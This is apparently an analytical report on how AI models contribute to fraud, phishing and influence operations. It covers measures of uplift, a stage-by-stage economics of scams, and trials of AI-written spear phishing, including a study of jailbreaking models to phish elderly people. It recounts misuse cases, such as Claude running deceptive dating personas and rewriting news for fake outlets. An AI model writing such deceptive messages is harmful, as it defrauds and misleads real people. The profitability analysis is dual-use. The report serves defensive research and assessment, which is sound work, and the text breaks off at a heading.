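# Fraud, social engineering and influence operations: assessing AI when the attack is made of language

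## Attacks made of language and the two kinds of help AI can give

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information. Swindlers did it by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century, then by telephone and email. Nearly everything they produce is language, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write fluently in most languages a victim is likely to speak. Other models clone voices and make portraits of people who do not exist. To judge how dangerous a new model is, assessors must decide what it adds to what swindlers could already do. They have had more practice judging what a model adds to weapons, and the habits they formed there do not suit social engineering well.

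In phishing, the attacker sends the same bait to many people, such as an email under a bank's name that warns of a locked account and links to a copy of the bank's sign-in page. Anyone who types a password there gives it to the attacker. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one recipient and writes to that person alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of the company's reports on accounts it has banned, describes something close to an example. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft English emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of employees of a Hong Kong consulting company.

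Business email compromise targets the people who pay a company's bills. For example, an accounts clerk gets an email in the chief executive's name and style, asking them to pay an invoice today into a new account. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 such complaints and puts the losses at about $3 billion, or some $120,000 per complaint.

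Impersonation scammers more often claim official authority. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose members posed as police and told people that they had committed serious crimes and had to pay a fine. Others in the network ran romance-baiting scams, in which they used a fake dating persona to build a bond with the target and then pitched an opportunity in cryptocurrency or gold. INTERPOL (2024), the international police organisation, asked the public to say "romance baiting" instead of "pig butchering", the fraudsters' own phrase for fattening up a victim before the slaughter, because the older name stigmatises victims.

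An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinions while hiding who is behind it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traces one to a French advertising agency. The agency ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters and matching accounts on X. It used Claude to rewrite real news stories with whatever political slant each customer seemed to want.

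All of these are text-native attacks: their main working part is language or media that a model can generate.

### Advice and action

"Uplift" is the field's usual term for the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve. A model can give an attacker two kinds, which discussions of AI risk often confuse. In information uplift, the model explains how to do something, such as win a lonely person's trust in order to defraud them, and the attacker must then do it. In execution uplift, the model does part of the attack itself, for example by holding the conversation with the lonely person.

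These two terms are not standard. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the US research institute RAND of how much AI helps people hack, also uses the term "execution" uplift, but there it means a boost across all the tasks of an attack, as opposed to "onboarding" help, which gets a novice started. In both cases, a person carries out the attack with AI's help.

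Measuring either kind of uplift requires a baseline of what the same attacker could do without AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres its method on this comparison, using the term marginal risk for the extra risk a model brings compared with existing tools such as web search. Its review of seven earlier studies of misuse found the analysis incomplete in six. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the same comparison to biology in a 2026 post, asking whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

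An experiment has now answered that question, at least for the models of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped lab to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading LLMs of the day, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

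The LLM group got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may not have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks from one of the tasks and found that much of the trouble came from the LLMs' advice rather than from a lack of hands-on skill. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials for the task, 27 ended up working with the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help a novice. LLMs already help novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer.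 In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an experiment cited in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Still, of the 29 people who had the plan right, 17 did not produce what they were trying to produce. Better text will raise the number who start with a good plan, but it will not supply cells or reagents or do the pipetting. In this kind of work, text is advice that a person has to carry out before any harm can occur.

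A scam message needs no further work once the model has written it. The fraudster can paste it into a chat window or let software send it. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with personas run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. Because Claude wrote the messages, nobody at the studio needed to learn from it how to flirt.

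The central claim about text-native attacks is that the model's output itself carries out the attack. If this is right, a common way of ranking dangers needs correcting. *From Thinker to Society*, a 2026 survey of security threats from AI agents (models that can use software tools and act over many steps), sets agents that carry an attack from reconnaissance to delivery in "stark contrast" with systems that "merely generate malicious text". That ranking makes sense for breaking into computers. In an analysis of hackers' techniques, Anthropic singled out one attack because the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate the whole thing, though the number of techniques was unremarkable. But "merely" is the wrong word for an email that gets an accounts clerk to wire money to a stranger, because the text is the part of the attack that deceives the clerk, and a model with no tools can write it.

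The claim also limits what can be inferred from laboratory trials. A null result in a trial like that of Hong and colleagues is evidence about people following instructions, but it is very weak evidence about fraud, where there may be no instructions to follow.

### What a message cannot do alone

An attack made of language succeeds only if the message reaches someone who believes it and then makes a payment, gives up a password or changes their mind. Any of these steps can fail, however well the message is written.

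Decent evidence supports this, some of it from the companies whose models the attackers used. OpenAI's February 2026 report calls the distribution network "an essential component of scams". It describes a Cambodian operation that sold Indonesian men a fictitious dating service and seems to have found many of its victims through targeted social media advertisements. The report also compares social media posts that an influence operation generated in a single batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, which OpenAI attributes mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were. The French agency's fake newsrooms published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them.

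Defences can also stop an attack after the message is written. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a spear-phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats propaganda and pathogens as parallel cases. AI can produce propaganda in bulk without supplying an audience, just as it can give laboratory guidance without supplying the biological materials.

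The parallel is useful, but in biology the missing materials keep the text from being turned into an act, whereas a missing audience only keeps the act from succeeding. A confidence trickster's handwritten letter also had to reach someone who would believe it, and nobody would have called the letter advice. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that the model itself does the deceptive part of an operation, but it limits what follows from that claim, because the deceptive part is not the whole operation.

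It is less clear how much the work other than writing limits the value of AI-written text, because some of that work can be automated too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group with links to Russian espionage had built AI workflows that registered web domains, configured the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The group's human member intervened mostly to adjust the workflows. Making the target believe the message is also largely the purpose of the wording. Other tasks are harder to automate. The dating-app studio mixed about one real person into the feed for every three AI personas, because suspicious users wanted a live video call and Claude could not provide one. How much fluent, easily produced text matters therefore depends on which stage holds an operation back, which varies by kind of attack.

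The baseline is a bigger problem for the claim than delivery is. Hardly any novice can make a virus, with or without a chatbot, so even a modest rise in success would be significant. But plenty of people can write a scam message, and scam compounds in Southeast Asia were already doing so with rooms full of workers, many of them victims of trafficking. Suppose a gang has forty people messaging targets. If it replaces thirty of them with a model and defrauds the same number of victims of the same sums, the model does most of the deceiving, but the gang has only cut its staff costs and the harm to victims is unchanged. If it instead keeps all forty people and uses the model to message ten times as many targets, the model has extended the gang's reach. An investigator who saw only the chat logs would find AI-written messages in both cases and could easily report them as the same.

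### Measuring the difference

Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as the boost in capability that AI gives an attacker, or how much more harm the attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks at it in terms of speed, scale and depth. The definition at least includes the measure an assessor of harm needs, which is the second one. The two measures can differ, as they do for the gang that only saves on wages and causes no more harm than it would without AI.

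The terms speed, scale and depth come from a discussion of hacking, and Anthropic does not say what each would mean for fraud. Speed and scale are easy to apply. Speed is how fast a gang can set up a scheme and answer its targets, and scale is how many people it can work on at once. Depth is harder to apply, because in hacking it suggests how far an intrusion goes into a network. The nearest equivalent in a scam would be how completely the victim is deceived, and so how much they lose, though that is an extrapolation.

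It is worth separating the three because one can change without the others. A model that lets one fraudster run a thousand conversations adds scale, but it may add no depth if a practised human would have got more out of each victim. Anthropic makes a related point about hacking. It describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes", and people directed every step of several of the worst intrusions it found. On its account, automation mostly lowers the attacker's costs and leaves the possible takings from each victim about the same, so targets who were previously too much trouble become worth pursuing.

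If that holds for fraud, the first visible effect of AI would be more attempts on more people, with the worst individual losses about the same as before. That bears on two questions the rest of the evidence has to settle. Fraud in which AI communicates with the victim is growing, and the first question is whether that growth reflects real execution uplift or a change of tools by gangs that would have found their victims anyway. The second concerns assessments of catastrophic risk, including the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangers that call for special safeguards. These were developed largely around weapons, where a model's text is advice, and they may give too little weight to harms that the text carries out directly.

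## Splitting an operation into stages and finding what limits it

A gang that uses a model instead of staff to chat with its targets may defraud more people, or it may only save on wages. To tell which, an assessor has to know what limited the gang before it used the model, and the practical way to find out is to list the operation's stages in order. Most frauds have six stages: finding targets, opening contact, conversation, proof of identity, payment and laundering. An influence operation has four: message, accounts, distribution and audience. At any given time, there is usually one limiting stage, which caps total output however fast the other stages become.

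### The fraud chain

| Stage | What a model can do | What still needs people or infrastructure | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Sort public or leaked data and profile each person | Contact lists, paid advertising | Platforms that carry the adverts, model provider |
| Opening contact | Write the first message in the target's language | Phone numbers, SIM cards, email domains, social media accounts | Telephone companies, email providers, platforms |
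| Conversation | Hold most text chats | Some supervision, handovers in awkward cases | Model provider, messaging platforms |
| Proof of identity | Make portraits, documents and cloned voices | Often a real person for a live video call | Platforms that verify users, targets who check independently |
| Payment | Talk the victim through the transfer | An account or crypto wallet to receive the money | Sending bank, receiving bank, crypto exchange |
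| Laundering | Help fake the identity papers for new accounts | People who lend or sell accounts, ways to cash out | Receiving bank, crypto exchange, police |

A model provider can cut off a gang only if the gang uses its service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without such a service, so the companies involved in later stages of the operation matter even when every provider polices its users well.

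Some frauds largely skip the conversation stage. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, distinguish click-based scams, whose first message links to a fake site, from reply-based scams, which try to start a conversation, for example with a text to a "wrong number". A click-based scam needs web domains and bulk-messaging tools but hardly any conversation. In the 175,430 exchanges they gathered from Reddit posts between June 2020 and December 2025, reply-based scams grew by about 100% a year and click-based scams by 57%, though some of that growth may come from increased reporting. The detection tools they tested did worst on reply-based scams, perhaps because a friendly greeting contains so little for a filter to check.

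Telephone companies can block the numbers scammers use without analysing what they say. Gangs respond by renting numbers and using disposable SIM cards, which they replace after detection, so blocking raises their costs but doesn't close the channel. British mobile networks also send banks real-time signals about possible scams, so the banks can intervene at a later stage. Stopping scams that start by phone or text could prevent large losses. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, these scams made up 17% of cases in which victims sent the money themselves, but 28% of the losses. Scams that started online made up 66% of cases and 32% of losses. These shares rely on victims' memories, and the origin of another 24% of losses is unknown.

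Many targets eventually ask for evidence that the person they are talking to exists. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Chatterbox, an LLM system that faced the same problem while posing as a potential victim to study scammers. It could send selfies but no audio or video, which limited the "proofs of life" it could give. Fraudsters can add other tools, but the dating-app studio that ran thousands of AI personas still brought in real people for video calls.

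### What banks can stop

Britain publishes unusually good figures on the payment stage. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim believes the story and makes the transfer. Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It covers about 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Since 30 October 2024, the law has let banks hold an outgoing payment for longer if they suspect fraud.

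That same month, banks and other payment firms had to start reimbursing most consumers who fall for an APP scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rules for Faster Payments, reports that in the first 18 months, to 31 March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims.

Reimbursing victims shifts the loss to payment firms but takes nothing from the fraudster. If the rules reduce fraud, they do so by giving firms a reason to stop payments, and there is fair evidence that they have. Frontier Economics, a consultancy the regulator hired to evaluate the policy, estimates that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative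 to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut it by more than 23%. That is the pattern one would expect if liability drove the change, but the rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group.

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict Frontier's 21% fall, since they show APP losses rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the case, while Frontier dates it by when the victim paid. UK Finance also objects that Frontier's method misses romance and investment scams, which victims are slow to recognise. Frontier's estimate does leave out anything reported more than six months after the payment. The 21% fall is therefore decent evidence about quick scams but weak evidence about slow ones, where chatbots should help scammers most because those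 scams depend most on long conversation.

The name check has a similar gap because it can't detect a lie about what the money is for. It works when the victim means to pay a real solicitor or their own bank and the fraudster supplies a different account. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell 18% in 2025, to £55.5 million, which UK Finance attributes partly to warnings during payment. In an investment scam, the victim pays the company they meant to pay, so the name matches. The victim trusts the company, so they ignore the warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look odd. Losses to investment scams rose 40%, to £221.5 million, though many of the scams probably began in earlier years.

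After the victim pays, the criminals launder the money, usually through mules, which are people or accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. British banks and their partners disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. The money moves quickly once it arrives, and Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Korean National Police, also reports that account freezes often lag behind withdrawals.

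AI can help with laundering too. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes to get past identity checks when opening accounts. The firms sell defences against this and give no count of cases, so it is hard to know how common it is. Even so, banks can close accounts opened this way.

Blocking one route may also push gangs onto another. Frontier estimates that between 2023 and 2025, consumers' losses on APP payments sent abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses on those sent to crypto exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. The reimbursement rules cover neither type of payment. The crypto losses were already rising before the rules began, and Frontier could not work out how much of either increase the rules had caused.

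Banks are the only companies in the chain that have to reimburse victims. They want platforms and telephone companies to contribute, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* also calls for a "step-change" from both. An assessor should therefore note who has a reason to block a stage as well as who can.

### The arithmetic

The fraud chain reduces to one multiplication:

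**revenue = contacts × reply rate × payment rate × average payment × share not blocked**

The payment rate is the share of repliers who go on to pay. The share not blocked is the fraction of attempted payments that the gang receives and keeps. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the revenue, and a model raises revenue only if it changes at least one of them.

The last term is the hardest to estimate. UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted *unauthorised* fraud in 2025, but that figure covers cases where the criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. It shouldn't be used for scams in which the customer insists on paying.

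A second formula covers labour. If a model takes over a share *p* of the work, output per worker rises by at most

**1/(1 − p)**

Automating half the work in an operation can at most double its output per worker. According to the interview study *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), scripted conversation occupies about 87% of the workforce in a romance-baiting operation. If a model took over all of that conversation, output per worker could rise to at most 1/0.13, or about 7.7 times, its original level. The gain would be smaller if the model needed supervision or lost victims whom a person would have kept.

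Higher output per worker also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since the gang may cut its staff instead. To defraud 7.7 times as many victims, a gang of 100 would have to assign everyone to the remaining jobs and find 7.7 times as many targets and enough accounts to receive their money.

### Why scammers used to turn people away

Conversation with targets has taken enough effort to shape what scammers write. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why emails promising a share of hidden millions name a country that many people associate with exactly this fraud. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. The scammers could surely have chosen a different country, since they invented the rest of the story.

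Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the implausible story saves labour. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Most of that time goes to people who are curious for a while and then see through the scam. An absurd email puts them off before they reply. A more sensible one would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

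The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose a share *d* of the people a scammer could talk to would pay, each of them yields a net gain *G*, and each of the others wastes a cost *C*. Talking to everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which rearranges to

**d > C/(G + C)**

If one person in a hundred pays, the gain from that person must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation for a scammer to profit from attacking everyone. If the gain is smaller, the scammer has to pick out likely victims, which gets much harder as they become rarer. In one of Herley's calculations, a tenfold fall in the share of potential victims cuts the number of people a profit-seeking scammer should attack about a thousandfold. Many people who would have paid are never attacked because finding them costs too much.

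Herley had no data on which emails succeed. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a post on the blog Cognition and Culture, suggests that beginners may be copying an old format and mostly failing with it. The objection is fair, and Herley's explanation of the Nigerian letters remains a conjecture. But the threshold follows from costs and gains alone, so it would hold even if that explanation were wrong.

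### When conversation is nearly free

The threshold falls as *C* falls. If *C* were zero, a scammer would profit from talking to everyone as long as anyone paid, which is roughly how spam works. But *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether LLMs will run a marketplace scam, points out that the scammer still pays for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, in every conversation. The scheme makes money only if tokens are very cheap, if most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or if those who pay give enough to cover the rest. Chatterbox gives a sense of the cost. It engaged with more than 500 scammer accounts over its deployment, and its LLM cost about $2 a day at peak, excluding the cost of the people who oversaw it.

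An invented example shows how much the cost of conversation can matter. A gang contacts 100,000 people, 1% reply, and 1% of those who reply pay $1,500 each. If nobody blocks a payment and sending the messages costs nothing, the gang has 1,000 conversations and takes $15,000 from ten victims. Human staff at $20 a conversation would cost $20,000, so the gang would lose $5,000. AI at $0.50 a conversation would cost $500, leaving a profit of $14,500. Using AI moves the break-even point from one payer in 75 conversations to one in 3,000.

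The gang with human staff would not run that scheme, but it could send a sillier letter, as Herley described. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 100 people answer it and five of them pay.

| Invented example | Profit with people ($20 a conversation) | Profit with AI ($0.50 a conversation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plausible letter: 1,000 replies, 10 victims | −$5,000 | $14,500 |
| Far-fetched letter: 100 replies, 5 victims | $5,500 | $7,450 |

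When AI replaces human staff, the plausible letter becomes more profitable than the far-fetched one. Switching to it doubles the number of victims, even though the model is no more persuasive than the staff it replaced. A test of persuasiveness alone would miss this execution uplift. If Herley was right, opening messages should become more believable as AI takes over the replies.

Payment controls also deter fraud less when conversation is cheap. In the example, banks would have to block about 73% of payments to make the far-fetched letter earn less than the cost of its human staff, but about 97% to make the plausible letter earn less than the cost of its AI. Each blocked payment still saves a victim's money.

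Cheaper attempts also help small operators. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. That scammer has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. At $0.50 an attempt, the same money buys 20,000 tries, and going broke first becomes very unlikely.

AI weakens one defence that Herley proposed, which was to feed scammers decoys who reply but never pay, as hobbyist "scambaiters" already did by hand. A thousand decoys would cost the gang in the example $20,000 if people answered them, but only $500 if a model did. Decoys can still be useful for finding the accounts that scammers want victims to pay into, so that someone can shut them down. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an LLM system that does this by talking to scammers. This use of decoys should remain more effective, because AI has done less to make accounts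 cheap.

### A faster stage is not a faster operation

The usual mistake in judging AI's effect is to measure how much one stage has sped up and report it as the gain for the whole operation. Another invented gang's messages bring in 1,000 replies a week, but its staff can handle only 400 conversations. One in a hundred of the people they talk to pays, so the staff bring in four payments a week. The gang's mule accounts can take eight payments before banks close them.

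The gang then switches to a model that can hold 100,000 conversations a week, 250 times as many as the staff could. But only 1,000 people have replied, and ten of them are willing to pay. The accounts can take only eight payments, so the takings just double. Conversation was the limiting stage and now the accounts are, so an even faster model would add nothing. If the banks learned to close the accounts after four payments, the whole gain would disappear.

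For any claimed speed-up, an assessor should ask which term in the revenue formula it raises and whether the later stages can handle the extra volume. Drafting a message in seconds instead of an hour raises no term if the gang already had more drafts than phone numbers to send them from.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of treating today's limit as permanent. A gang that has cut its conversation costs from $20,000 to $500 can spend the savings on more accounts, and it can steer victims towards crypto if banks get stricter. The limiting stage can change within months, so any assessment of it needs a date.

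### The influence chain

In an influence operation, the message is the easiest stage to automate. A model can write, translate and slant posts and articles, though the model provider can ban the user if it notices. Accounts are harder to automate because each one needs an email address or phone number and starts with no followers, even if a model can invent the person behind it, including a portrait and biography. Platforms can demand verification or remove a whole network of accounts at once, and web hosts and domain registrars can take down fake news sites.

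Distribution depends on things a model can't simply write: an established following, paid adverts, a recommendation algorithm that picks up the post, or a real politician or newspaper that repeats it. Platforms control most of these and can limit a post's reach without deleting it. The audience must be real people. Software can fake likes and replies, which may fool the client paying for the campaign, but it can't make anyone read an article or change their mind. Nobody can block this stage the way a bank blocks a transfer, though journalists and researchers can warn readers about who is behind a campaign.

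This chain doesn't end in a payment, so there is no money to hold, refund or count. Counting posts instead would repeat the mistake in the previous example. In the batch of posts that OpenAI compared, views depended mostly on how popular the posting accounts already were. Ten times as many posts from the accounts without followers would probably have achieved very little. The message can still be the limiting stage for an operation that has well-followed accounts but nobody who writes the audience's language properly, and a model could make a large difference there.

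## Testing whether AI-written phishing works

Phishing is the easiest text-native attack to test because researchers can send people a harmless imitation and count how many follow the link. The resulting click rate stands in for the reply rate in the revenue formula and leaves out everything after it. Two trials of AI-written spear phishing seem to disagree even on this narrow measure. The AI did as well as human experts in one trial, but in the other a person drew more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI.

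### How a trial works

Researchers divide the recipients at random and send each group a different kind of email. Each email has a unique link, so the server can record who clicked, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the test. Several design decisions can skew the results, so researchers should make them before sending any emails.

Researchers testing AI-written phishing must choose what to compare it with. If they compare it with a generic mass email, the trial can show that tailored messages work better, but not that AI tailors them as well as a person would. To test that, they must also send some recipients messages that a skilled person wrote for them, and decide how long that person may spend on each.

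The story a phishing email tells also affects how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. An email with a threat about course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of its recipients, while the average across all eight versions was 13.3%. If the AI's email and the human's email tell different stories, a trial comparing them may mostly measure the effect of the stories.

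It is hard to get informed consent for a phishing test without affecting the result, because people who know a test is coming are more careful. Some researchers mislead volunteers and explain afterwards, while others run tests as part of an employer's compulsory training. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites the ethical problems of testing on targeted individuals and has volunteers rate emails instead. Ratings are safer to collect, but people judge an email differently when a researcher has asked them to look at it.

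Finally, researchers have to define success. They can count clicks per person or per email, and divide by emails sent or emails delivered. These choices change some of the published figures a good deal.

### Two trials

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the rest of the study afterwards. For two of the four groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email from it. In one of these groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the email before it was sent. They judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient, while 4% described the wrong person. The volunteers had given their university and field when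 they signed up, which made them easier to find.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security, August 2026) tested about 7,700 employees of a German university. The study's software started with only an email address, read the top five search results, wrote a profile, chose a plausible fake sender and composed the email. For 100 randomly chosen employees, a senior researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Other employees got a generic email, written either by a person or by GPT-4o.

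| Trial | Emails | Clicks / emails | Click rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam (control) | 3 / 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| | Human experts | 13 / 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| | Automated | 14 / 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| | Automated with human help | 14 / 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person | 79 / 1,918 | 4.1% | 3–5% |
| | Generic, by AI | 65 / 1,735 | 3.7% | 3–5% |
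| | Personalised, automated | 330 / 3,177 | 10.4% | 9–11% |
| | Personalised, by a person | 24 / 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the automated personalised emails because they divide by emails sent for that group. The figure in the table is based on emails delivered, which they use for the other three groups.

### What the numbers can bear

With about 25 people in a group, a click rate is a rough estimate. The usual margin of error for a rate *p* among *n* people is

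**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

For a rate of one half and a group of 25, the margin of error is 0.196, or about 20 percentage points either way. The margin is wider when comparing two such groups, so the tie between the AI and the experts means an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 28 points. A trial like this would need roughly 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 14-point gap, the size that Czybik and colleagues found.

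*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* tested a short prompt in a phishing simulation in health care. People who read the prompt beforehand clicked 44% of the time, compared with 65% for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and the gap between click rates of 12% and 54% is large. The cause of the gap is less clear. The control email was ordinary spam about a paid workshop, which they toned down until email providers accepted it. The AI's emails had different topics, better writing and far more personal detail, and any of these could have brought in the extra clicks.

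Others have nevertheless repeated that comparison. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report gives a 54% click rate for automated phishing and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, which covers the report, adds "than human ones" in its headline. The figures match those of Heiding and colleagues, but in that study human experts also got 54%, and the 4.5-fold difference was with spam, which got 12%.

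Czybik and colleagues' trial is large enough that chance matters much less, but their main claim, that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, relies on an uneven comparison. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and those people clicked on 32 of the 547 that arrived, or 5.9%. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The paper's own multiple, 2.74, seems to include the hand-written personalised emails as well as the automated ones.

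### Why the experts tied in one trial and won in the other

Chance could explain some of the disagreement, since a 14-point gap fits within Heiding and colleagues' margin of error, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. In the German trial, the person's click rate was 2.3 times the AI's, and a proportional difference that large would probably have shown up even in groups of 25.

The studies differed most in how much effort the humans put in. Heiding and colleagues' experts were the researchers themselves, and they wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, for all 24 people in their group. Czybik and colleagues' researcher looked up every target. In 11 of the 24 emails from Heiding and colleagues' experts, the link accidentally covered several lines of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference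 may be noise, but if the whole group had clicked at the lower rate, the experts would have scored 38% and the AI would have appeared to beat them.

The two trials also used different models. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that ran on a single graphics card. They wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services, and the university's privacy rules were another reason to run models locally. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models available at the time. Every model in both trials is far behind those of late 2026.

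The difference in populations explains the overall click rate better than it explains whether human-written or AI-written emails got more clicks. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails related to their interests, while the German employees had regular phishing training and got a warning a week before the first message. Both conditions affected human-written and AI-written emails alike. But a single broad invitation to do research also suits a group of students and researchers, which would have helped the experts.

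The results suggest that the AI's weakness in the German trial was research rather than writing. Generic emails by GPT-4o and by a person did about equally well, but the person did better when the task was to turn search results into a message for one individual. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier trial with 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation did as well as those by communications professionals.

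The automated emails' results with different targets also support this. The emails drew clicks from 12.7% of the people with the shortest profiles but only 6.3% of those with the longest. This is more likely because the small models handled long profiles badly than because people with long profiles are warier, since both groups clicked on generic emails about equally often, at roughly 5.5%. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles tended to drift further from the facts in them. Current models are much better at search and summary, so the gap has probably narrowed, though measuring by how much would take a new trial.

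### Later trials

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. They report that the emails "compromised" 11% of participants, meaning that 12 people clicked a link. Each person got up to three emails, so the rate per email was 4.5% (12 out of 268), close to the rate for generic emails among the German employees. The trial had no younger group, no human-written emails and no control, so it can't show that older people are easier to fool or that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

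In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of personal detail about them. The lowest level named only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, which fits the trouble that the small models had in Germany. As the detail increased, people who would not click also became less likely to report the email and more likely to just delete it, which in a real company would leave the security team with fewer warnings. Participants knew the emails were fake, and the results reflect what they said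 they would do.

Maroni (2026), a thesis from Milan, tested an automated system that likewise starts from an email address. The system's personalised emails had a substantially higher click rate than a generic one, even among technically aware people. Because the comparison was again with a generic email, the thesis doesn't show how AI compares with a skilled person.

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* compares AI-written phishing with phishing written by human red teams, and repeats the comparison over time. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it benefits if AI phishing looks dangerous.

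| Hoxhunt's tests | Fell for human-written emails | Fell for AI-written emails |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% |

AI overtook Hoxhunt's human experts, as Hoxhunt reports, because the human rate nearly halved between 2023 and 2025 while the AI rate fell only slightly. If users had become better at spotting phishing in general, the AI did improve, since its rate held steady against users who were harder to fool, but it may not have improved if the human-written emails had got worse or more familiar.

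### Cost per click

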